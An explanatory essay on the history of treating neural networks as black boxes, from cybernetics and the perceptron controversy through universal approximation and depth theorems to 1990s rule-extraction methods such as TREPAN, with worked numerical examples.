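# Why neural networks were long treated as black boxes, and the attempts to explain them as deep learning grew

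## What "black box" meant when said of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of a simple element called a unit, or neuron. Engineers choose how many units there are and how they connect, and a training procedure then sets the numbers on the connections using examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. Such networks now recognise images, translate between languages and generate chatbot replies. The largest contain trillions of connection numbers, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them all. Yet for decades people called networks black boxes and described them mainly by their outputs and how often these were right. This mattered more after 2012, when deep learning (training networks with several layers of units) became the main method of artificial intelligence and explanations of why it worked lagged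 behind.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results to its own constant, called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, with the inputs at the bottom, the output at the top and "hidden" units in between. The name is slightly misleading because a hidden unit's value is as easy to read as any other.

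Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output, which for simplicity just adds what reaches it. The task is to return 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Logicians call this function exclusive-or, or XOR. The network has eight adjustable numbers, its parameters: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, two biases, and two weights from the hidden units to the output. Suppose that all four input weights start at 1, that A has bias 0 and B has bias −1, and that the output weights are 1 from A and −1 from B. Computing the output from the inputs, layer by layer, is a forward pass. When both inputs are 1 it goes like this:

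- A = (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + 0 = 2
- B = (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) − 1 = 1
- output = (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 1

The right answer is 0. The error, measured as half the squared difference between the right answer and the output, is 0.5.

Gradient descent reduces this error in small steps. For each parameter, it calculates how fast the error would rise if the parameter grew slightly, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. This is difficult for hidden units because the examples don't specify correct values for them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) gave an efficient rule in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*: the change in a weight equals a small constant (the learning rate) times the error signal at the receiving unit times the value of the sending unit. The output's error signal is the right answer minus the actual one, which is −1 here. A hidden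 unit's signal is the output's signal times the weight joining them, which is −1 for A and +1 for B. (Each signal also includes the slope of the unit's nonlinear function, which is always 1 in this example.) The method is called backpropagation because the signals pass from the output back towards the inputs. The update below uses a learning rate of 0.1 and treats each bias as a weight on a constant input of 1.

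| Parameter | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight from an input to A | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bias of A | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Each weight from an input to B | 1 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Bias of B | −1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Weight from A to the output | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight from B to the output | −1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

A second forward pass on the same inputs gives A = 1.7, B = 1.3 and an output of −0.07, close to the required 0. But when only one input is on, the network now returns 0.42, whereas before the step it correctly returned 1. Even so, the step reduced the total error over the four possible inputs from 0.5 to about 0.34, and training consists of many such steps.

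This procedure does not guarantee a good result. If a network has no hidden units and its units only add, the error forms a bowl over the space of weights, and gradient descent is bound to reach the bottom. With hidden units, the surface may have hollows where the descent gets stuck. Rumelhart and colleagues reported, as their main empirical finding, that this apparently fatal problem did not matter in a wide variety of tasks. The finding came from simulations and did not explain why the hollows did so little harm.

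### From sealed equipment to cybernetics

The phrase "black box" comes from the radar work of the Second World War, when the Radiation Laboratory at MIT housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. An engineer could think of such a component in terms of what it did to a signal, without opening it.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated the engineer's situation as a general problem. (Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines.) Someone receives a sealed box, may apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals and observe what happens at its output terminals, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby reported that this sometimes literally happened, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. His other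 examples include a clinician studying a patient with brain damage and a child working a door handle without seeing the latch.

The experimenter works from a "protocol", a timed record of inputs and outputs. Ashby imagined one for a box that had fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the box hums steadily at 240 cycles a second; at 11.19 the experimenter pushes over a switch marked K and the note rises to 480; at 11.20 he presses another button by accident and the box becomes 20 degrees hotter. With a long enough record, he can look for regularities and use them to predict what the box will do. Ashby held that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, everything anyone can learn about the box comes from rearranging the protocol.

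Different mechanisms can produce the same record of inputs and outputs, so the record cannot establish which mechanism is inside the box. Wiener used this fact in the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). He defined a black box as an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input but whose structure we need not know. In a white box, the builder has set the relation between input and output according to a definite plan. Wiener described feeding the same random noise into a black box and a set of white boxes, then adjusting how much each white box contributes until the combination does what the black box does, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

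This is similar to training a neural network, where one also adjusts a known apparatus until its outputs match given ones. But the trained network does not fit either of Wiener's definitions very well. Its owner has complete information about its structure, so it is not a black box, but nobody planned how the input would lead to the output, so it is hardly a white box either. Writers who called neural networks black boxes therefore had to mean something new by the phrase, and they did not all mean the same thing.

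### Hidden, ignored or not understood

Some people who call a network a black box mean that they cannot see inside it, which is often true for outsiders. According to an explainer in Scientific American, developers frequently keep the finished model secret to protect their intellectual property, and some obscure the training data instead. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are too complex for anyone to understand and models that are opaque only to people without access. For example, a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is closed to outsiders, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow.

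In 2015 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised a definition that blurs this difference, in which we observe inputs and outputs but "we cannot tell how one becomes the other". *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) points out that critics have since used the metaphor both to say that people don't understand how a system works and to protest that opacity blocks public scrutiny. The two complaints call for different remedies. A requirement to publish a network's weights would address the secrecy, but might not help anyone understand how the network turns inputs into outputs.

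Others mean that there is no need to look inside. If a network gives the right answer on thousands of examples outside its training data, one can argue that it is reliable, however it works. This is a reasonable position, and people rely on many drugs and machines on the same grounds. But a test covers only what the tester thought of. In the early 1990s the roboticist Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van, and it failed when the van came to a bridge. According to Scientific American, he had to test the network extensively with various images to find that its steering had depended on roadside grass, which the bridge lacked. He found the fault by Ashby's method of varying inputs and recording outputs, but only after the network had failed.

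In the remaining sense, the inside of the network is visible but nobody understands it. The same explainer notes that researchers apply the phrase even to a "glass box", a system whose algorithm, data and model are all public. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) compares such a network to the human mind as a behaviourist treats it, with a stimulus, a response and a blank in between. The comparison fits the way people talked about networks, but it makes their lack of understanding seem more excusable than it was. A behaviourist could not record every neuron in a living brain, whereas the owner of a network can record every unit on every input.

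If a network's weights are available, its inside can be seen, so it can be a black box only in the sense that nobody needs to understand how it works, or that nobody does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still calls deep learning "famously a black-box learning method", but attributes the difficulty to complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden.

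### Two descriptions of one network

A functional account describes a network by the mapping from inputs to outputs that it computes, or by how well it performs. A structural account explains the behaviour by the parts (weights, units, layers) and by how training formed them. The small network from above allows both. Suppose that training has ended with the same numbers as at the very start, except that the weight from B to the output is now −2 instead of −1. (These numbers solve the task exactly; they are not the only ones that do.)

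The functional account is that the network computes XOR correctly in all four cases. A structural account requires looking at the hidden units. A counts the inputs that are on, and B is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is A minus twice B, so when both inputs are on, it is 2 − 2 = 0. This explains why the network gets the hard case right. We can also predict from it that changing the −2 back to −1 would make the network return 1 whenever at least one input is on.

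The functional account is equally true of quite different networks. Rumelhart and colleagues drew one for XOR with a single hidden unit, which switches on only when its input exceeds 1.5. The two inputs also connect directly to the output unit, each with weight 1, and the hidden unit connects to it with weight −2. The output unit switches on when its total exceeds 0.5. This network and the one with A and B give the same answers on the four cases of the task. But if one input is 0.4 and the other is 0, the network with A and B returns 0.4, while theirs returns 0. Testing on the original four cases could not have revealed this difference, but anyone who reads the weights can work it out in advance.

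A person can read a network with eight parameters this way in a minute. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a network with billions. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have suggested that understanding a large network may have to mean understanding the short recipe used to train it.

Their suggestion depends on a distinction within structural accounts. Describing what A and B do explains the trained network, but not how the −1 became −2. Explaining that requires following the training. At the start, the network was wrong only when both inputs were on, and that error pushed the weight from B downward, as the table shows. The starting values also matter. If A and B had begun as exact copies, with equal weights to the output, every update would have changed them in the same way. They would have kept acting as a single hidden unit, and this kind of network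 cannot compute XOR with only one.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use "prediction opacity" for not knowing what real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how the weights evolve during training. They trace learning opacity to feedback, since each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and to training's sensitivity to the initial weights and the data. Because these are properties of how networks learn, they conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. How much that matters depends on what one wants to know. We may well never understand the exact path of every weight, but Simon and colleagues expect simple laws for coarse averages over many weights. They compare this study of training to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks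 contain, to biology. Success in one does not bring success in the other, and mostly different people have worked on them.

### A dated outline

- **1943:** Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts describe networks of idealised nerve cells in the language of logic.
- **1958:** Frank Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron, a network that learns to sort inputs into two classes by correcting its errors.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert prove that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute certain functions, XOR among them.
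- **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), bring the training of hidden units to a wide audience. Others had worked out the method from 1970 onward.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep network, greatly outperforms rival systems at recognising images in the ImageNet contest.
- **2022:** ChatGPT brings large language models, i.e. networks trained on huge amounts of text, into general use.

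Opinions differ on how much about neural networks is still not understood. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The mathematician and Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman expressed the more common view in his Time essay of 30 November 2026, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*.

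## From perceptrons to universal approximation: which functions can a network represent?

Before asking how a network does its task, one can ask whether any setting of its weights would do it. This question about representation is easier than most about networks, because mathematicians can answer it without training one. Work on it produced some of the field's first precise results, and later a theorem that people often cite to explain why neural networks work.

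### The perceptron and its convergence theorem

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's first perceptron machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 inputs, 512 association units and 8 output units (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Each association unit received fixed connections from at most 40 points of the retina, and training changed only the weights from the association units to the outputs.

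The US Navy paid for the project and announced it in July 1958. The New York Times then told readers to expect a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field, and it was correct 97 times out of 100. Olazaran points out that it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random, because it compared patterns by how much they overlapped on the retina.

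Rosenblatt also had a theorem, which Marvin Minsky of MIT at first did not believe. It concerns a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold can be treated as one more weight, on a constant input of 1. The training rule changes the weights only when the unit's output is wrong. It adds the input values to the weights if the output should have been 1, and subtracts them if it should have been 0. The convergence theorem guarantees that if some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule reaches such a set after a finite number of corrections.

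The proof is short. Let u be a list of weights, scaled to length 1, that gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest input. Training starts with weights w of zero. Each correction increases the overlap of w with u by at least γ, so after k corrections w has length at least kγ. Because the rule acts only when w misclassifies an example, each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of w, so after k corrections w has length at most R√k. Both bounds can hold only if k is at most (R/γ)². For the logical function AND, which weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 compute, the limit is 51 corrections.

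All this depends on suitable weights existing in the first place.

### What one threshold unit cannot do

For XOR, they do not exist. Call the two weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four cases require:

- both inputs 0, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- only the first input 1, output 1: w₁ > t
- only the second input 1, output 1: w₂ > t
- both inputs 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line.

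A perceptron can avoid this if one of its association units is connected to both inputs. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert therefore asked how much of the retina the association units must be connected to. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. A low-order perceptron reaches its answer by combining small, local observations, which is why they found this kind of computation interesting.

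They also studied parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points is odd or even. They proved that a perceptron can compute it only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. To see why, suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity on n points. Shuffling the points does not affect parity, so the perceptron's weighted sum, averaged over all shuffles, still falls on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of active points. As m runs from 0 to n, the average must switch sides of the threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n. On the Mark 1's retina, at least one association unit would need 400 connections instead of 40.

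Minsky and Papert also considered whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected, or all in one piece, when each association unit sees only a small circle of the retina. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end alone would join the pieces, but both changes together would leave them separate. No association unit sees both ends, so the two changes add independently to the weighted sum, which leads to the same contradiction as XOR. They noted that an ordinary serial program can decide whether a figure is connected with very little memory.

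### How the book was used against the field

The theorems covered perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights. Neural network researchers already knew that hidden units could remove some of the limits, but they had no good way to train them. For multilayer machines, Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described checking this judgement as an important research problem.

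Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this interpretation was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argues that it helped legitimise symbolic AI as that approach became established, although researchers in the area had not settled what the proofs meant.

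The interviews in Olazaran's earlier thesis also make it doubtful that Minsky and Papert's book alone caused the field's decline. A group at Stanford Research Institute had left neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow at Stanford had moved into signal processing. Widrow thought that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. But Olazaran adds that many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they may have contributed to the decline before 1969.

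Minsky and Papert's accounts of their own part do not quite agree. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that more than half of the book reported things perceptrons can do, and that a field in search of one universal mechanism had appropriated it as proof that networks were bad in general. He admitted some hostility and a wish to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications. Minsky had told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those".

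Olazaran even argues that nothing made Minsky and Papert's case intrinsically superior to their opponents'. For multilayer networks this seems fair, since neither side had more than an intuition or a hope. But it understates how serious the lack of a training method was, because Rosenblatt's group could not have answered *Perceptrons* with better arguments alone.

### Universal approximation

By the late 1980s, researchers were training hidden units with backpropagation, and they asked again which functions a network could represent. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether the recent successes reflected some deep capability or were "merely flukes". They and Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, independently proved that one hidden layer is enough for universal approximation.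 Ken-ichi Funahashi published a closely related proof the same year.

Cybenko's version uses sigmoid units, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as their input goes from very negative to very positive. A network with N of them in one hidden layer computes

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

where x is the list of inputs, σ is the sigmoid function, and the other letters are adjustable weights. Take any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε, however small. The theorem is that for some N and some weights, G(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε at every x. Hornik and colleagues allowed σ to be any function that never decreases and goes from 0 to 1, even one with jumps. They also showed that a network can approximate functions that are not continuous, except on a set of inputs that has a small probability of occurring.

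With a single input, one can build the approximation by hand. If the weight into a sigmoid unit is large, the unit acts as a step: σ(1000(x − 0.3)) is almost 0 when x is below 0.3 and almost 1 when it is above. Subtracting a second step at 0.4 leaves a bump with height 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and close to 0 elsewhere. Ten such bumps side by side can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 if each is multiplied by the value of the curve at its midpoint, so that the one from 0.3 to 0.4 has height 0.1225. This staircase uses 20 sigmoid units and is never more than 0.1 away from the curve, provided the first and last bumps extend slightly beyond the ends of the interval. With a hundred narrower bumps, the error stays below 0.01.

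With two inputs this is harder, because a pair of sigmoid units makes a long ridge across the plane instead of an isolated bump. A second hidden layer can pick out the place where ridges cross, and Cybenko had earlier given a constructive proof for two hidden layers. For one hidden layer he argued by contradiction. He supposed that the sums G could not approximate some continuous function, then derived the contradiction from the fact that sigmoids approach step functions as they get steeper. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no way to calculate them.

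### What the theorem leaves out

Cybenko proved only that a suitable network exists, and he suspected "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of problems would need astronomical numbers of units. The staircase suggests a possible reason. Ten intervals suffice for one input, but a grid with ten intervals per input has 100 cells for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, and a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

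The universal approximation theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the weights. Papert noted that a simulated network had taken 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle to learn XOR, which a network with a handful of hand-chosen weights can compute. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain that number. The theorem cannot explain it, because it would still be true if training had taken ten repetitions or had never succeeded.

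The theorem also leaves open what the hidden units do. The bump network is in effect a lookup table, and a trained network that fits the same curve may work completely differently. Mathematicians had long known that polynomials and sums of sine waves can also approximate any continuous function, so this ability does not distinguish neural networks from older methods. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any n values at any n distinct inputs. Such a network can therefore fit pure noise, so this result does not explain why trained networks generalize to new examples.

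The theorem still has value. The psycholinguist Levelt (1990) remarked that years spent building knowledge into a network are wasted if the network cannot represent it. After 1989, researchers no longer had to worry that a network with a hidden layer might have a limit like the perceptron's.

But the theorem also encouraged people to explain failures without looking inside the network. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any lack of success in applications must come from "inadequate learning, insufficient numbers of hidden units" or a target that the inputs do not determine. The logic is hard to fault, but "inadequate learning" covers most of what one would want to understand, and someone can act on all three diagnoses by training the network for longer, adding units, or collecting more informative inputs. The proof also worked for any number of inputs and any squashing function, and Hornik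 (1991) went on to treat more general unit functions. It was then natural to think of networks as interchangeable devices for fitting functions, whose internal details were a matter of convenience. This functional account is still a normal way to introduce the subject. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, begins from the statement that "neural networks are function approximators", but concedes that theory lagged far behind practice for much of the past fifteen years.

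### Barron's rate

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, gave a partial answer to Cybenko's question about the number of units. He described how much a function oscillates by a constant C: split the function into waves, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. If the inputs lie within a distance r of zero, then some network with n sigmoid units in one hidden layer has an average squared error of at most

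(2rC)² / n

The rate does not depend on the number of inputs, d, so doubling the number of units halves the bound whether there are two inputs or a hundred.

Older methods fix their building blocks in advance, such as a set of n waves or polynomials, and adjust only how much of each to use. Barron proved that no such set can keep the error below the order of (1/n)^(2/d) for all functions with the same limit on C. When d is 100, halving this bound takes 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) times as many terms. A network avoids this bound because it also adjusts the weights into its hidden units, so it can fit its building blocks to the function.

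Barron's proof works like an opinion poll. He wrote the function as an average over an infinite population of sigmoid units. The average of n units drawn at random from that population approximates the function, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Unlike universal approximation, Barron's result identifies a reason in the network's structure why it might do better than competing methods. Barron acknowledged two major limitations. C may itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, making the bound of little use, although he gave many examples where it grows only moderately. He also knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks in a reasonable time. In his words, he had avoided the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity".

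### Why depth can save units

Cybenko's and Barron's theorems concern a single hidden layer, whereas the networks that became successful after 2012 had many. A simple function called the tent map shows what the extra layers can do. It rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units compute it. (ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that turns negative sums into zero.)

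tent(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same pair gives a function with two peaks and four straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first tent rises from 0 to 1, so the second rises and falls once. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first tent falls from 1 back to 0, and the second rises and falls again. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies, with 20 units in ten layers, produce 1,024 pieces.

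In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds one bend to the output, at the point where its weighted sum crosses zero. With N units, the graph has at most N bends and N + 1 straight pieces, so 1,024 pieces require at least 1,023 units.

| Copies of the tent map | Straight pieces | ReLU units, deep network | ReLU units, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | at least 31 |
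| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | at least 1,048,575 |

This count is for computing the function exactly, but Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, showed that a smaller shallow network cannot even come close. If a network has too few pieces, its graph is a straight line over many of the teeth, so it cannot follow the target up and down. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the theorem, for every sufficiently large L, a network with on the order of L² layers and L² units can compute a function that no network with at most L layers and 2^L units can approximate well.

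Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found that one additional layer can make an exponential difference in the width a network needs. They constructed a function that depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. A small network with two hidden layers can express it, roughly by computing the distance in the first layer and applying a function of one variable to it in the second. A network with one hidden layer can't get below a certain constant error unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof covers virtually all activation functions in use, including sigmoids and ReLUs.

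Both of these functions were designed to make the point. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, studied multiplication, a more ordinary function. According to Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, they showed that a problem with 100 input variables takes 2¹⁰⁰ neurons in one layer but only about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over two layers. But depth cannot replace width altogether. The same article describes Jesse Johnson's proof that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs, a network cannot form a closed boundary around a cluster of points, however many layers it has.

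### How far this explains trained networks

Recent textbooks and reviews disagree about how much these theorems achieve. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) credits the work on depth with a "solid theoretical justification" for deep architectures. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the value of Telgarsky's theorem conceptual, which seems more accurate. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest several years before Telgarsky or Eldan and Shamir published their proofs, so its designers cannot have chosen its depth because of them. Even in 2019, the mathematician Boris Hanin told Quanta Magazine that engineers often made such choices by trial and error. *Deep Learning Volatility* (2019), a paper on pricing financial options, shows how the theorems are used in practice. It cites universal approximation, and then Eldan and Shamir's result to justify having several layers. For the number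 of layers, however, it relies on experimental findings that more than four hidden layers bring little improvement.

A more serious problem is that a depth theorem describes what a network can represent with the best possible weights. If the weights out of each pair of units in the tent-map network are 0.45 times what they should be, the first tent peaks at 0.45 and its output never reaches the second layer's bend at ½. The same happens in every later layer, so the ten layers produce two straight pieces instead of 1,024. Both networks have the same architecture, and Telgarsky's theorem does not show which one training would produce.

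Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied that problem using data with a fractal structure, where coarse patterns contain ever finer ones. Only deep networks can represent such data efficiently, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail when most of the data depends on the finest details, even though good weights exist. Training could succeed when a shallower network could already get a fair part of the answer from the coarse pattern. They conjectured that this holds in general. If they are right, the functions on which deep networks have the greatest advantage over shallow ones are among those that deep networks are least likely to learn, and the success of depth in practice must come largely from problems that a shallow network could already partly solve.

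## Extracting rules from trained networks in the 1990s

After the universal approximation theorem, nobody could object that a network was unable to represent the right function, but people who relied on a network's answers also wanted to know how it reached them. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Baron (1994) surveyed the attempts to find out. He first cited universal approximation, then wrote that one of the main drawbacks of networks was that they appear as "black boxes", unable to explain their decisions. The complaint was already common, and researchers had been trying to answer it since backpropagation came into use.

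### Early looks at hidden units

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made one of the first attempts to explain a network they had trained. As Baron describes it, they trained the network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, until it could name the relative when given a person and a relationship. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed who was Italian. Yet one hidden unit had opposite weights for people in matching positions in the two trees, so its value indicated nationality. Another unit indicated the person's generation, and another the branch of the family.

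NETtalk was a much larger network that learned to pronounce English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units, 26 outputs and 18,629 adjustable numbers, and it reached 95% accuracy on the 1,000 most common English words. But Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, wrote that little was known about which pronunciation patterns it had learned.

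About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the hidden units as a group. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they calculated the average activity of each of the 80 units, then used a clustering method to group the pairings with the most similar averages. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowel pairings tended to group by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by sound. Two further networks, trained from other random starting weights, ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same groups.

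Nobody could have learned this from NETtalk's outputs. The finding also suggests that a weight-by-weight explanation of such a network would describe accidents of the starting values. However, the clusters only show which inputs the network treats alike, not how it converts letters to sounds. The split between vowels and consonants is also not very surprising, because the output units represent sounds by features such as vowel height and voicing, which mostly differ between the two. A network that pronounces well will almost inevitably treat them differently.

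Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) got further with a smaller network, which distinguished the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. Its inputs were the strength of the echo at each frequency, and the version they analysed had three hidden units. They multiplied each input by its weight into a hidden unit to see which parts of an echo raised or lowered the unit's activity. According to Baron, the weights at both ends of the frequency range were negative, so an echo spread over many frequencies turned the hidden units off. Bands of positive and negative weights alternated in between. Gradual changes in the echo's strength cancelled out across neighbouring bands, but sharp changes did not.

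Cylinders usually gave wide echoes, which left all three hidden units quiet, and the output defaulted to "cylinder". Even a weak response from one hidden unit was enough to produce the output "rock". Some rocks also gave wide echoes, and the network identified these by the exact positions of peaks and gaps. This is a structural account, and one could use it to design an echo that the network would misclassify. But the analysis depended on the network having only three hidden units and inputs that people can view as a curve.

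### Reading rules from the weights

Each of these analyses suited one network and one task. Researchers wanted a general method, and many wanted it to produce if-then rules, which the expert systems of the time already used. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defined the goal as a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

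One family of methods derives rules from a network's weights. For example, a unit might have three inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 2 and a bias of −3, and fire if the total is above zero. One active input gives 2 − 3 = −1, and two give 4 − 3 = 1, so the unit fires when at least two of the three inputs are on. This is an "m-of-n" rule. Expressing it with only "and" takes three separate rules, one for each pair of inputs.

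Uneven weights can also give a readable rule. In Craven's example, a unit has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The unit can't fire without the first input, since the others add up to 8 at most. With the first input on, it fires if at least two of three conditions hold: the second input is on, the third is on, and the fifth is off.

A program has to search for such rules. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so 20 inputs allow 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations. The sign of a weight shows whether its input raises or lowers the unit's activation, which leaves two options per input and about a million combinations. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik reduced the search further by grouping weights of similar size and treating the weights in each group as equal. For a network with several layers, these methods find rules for every unit and then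 chain them together.

Chaining the rules treats each hidden unit as either on or off, but a unit's output is often somewhere in between. If the unit with three weights of 2 is a sigmoid unit, it outputs 0.73 when two inputs are on and 0.95 when all three are. Suppose the next unit has a weight of 10 and a bias of −8. Its total is −0.7 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so it fires only when all three inputs are on, whereas the chained rules predict that it will fire when any two are.

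Some researchers changed the training to avoid this problem. One method pushed all the weights towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit would translate directly into a rule. Craven objected that if an ordinary network is the most accurate model for a task, a readable network trained in some other way does not explain it. He also pointed out that hidden units often work together, as in NETtalk, so a correct rule for one of them may mean nothing to the reader.

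### TREPAN

The other family of methods ignores the weights and studies the network's answers. Its best-known member from this period is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), designed to turn any trained network into a decision tree, i.e. a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. It works like this:

1. Feed the training examples to the network and label each with the network's answer, right or wrong.
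2. Start with a tree that consists of a single end point, or leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where another question could most improve agreement with the network. The score is the share of examples that reach the leaf, times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that 40% of examples reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. One that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and goes first.
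4. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the leaf, invent more. Draw each feature at random from the values it takes in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to this leaf, and have the network label the results.
5. Find the single-feature question that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by adding conditions to make an m-of-n question.
6. Split the leaf. A new leaf is finished if the network gives nearly all of its examples the same answer. Otherwise it joins the queue.
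7. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 questions.

The fourth step gives TREPAN an advantage over programs that learn a tree directly from data. Those programs have fewer examples to work with as the tree grows, so the questions lower in the tree are often poor. TREPAN can get as many labels as it needs.

Craven and Shavlik tested their method for extracting a decision tree from a trained network on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and identifying US Congress members' parties from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program for learning trees from data. Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree.

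| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

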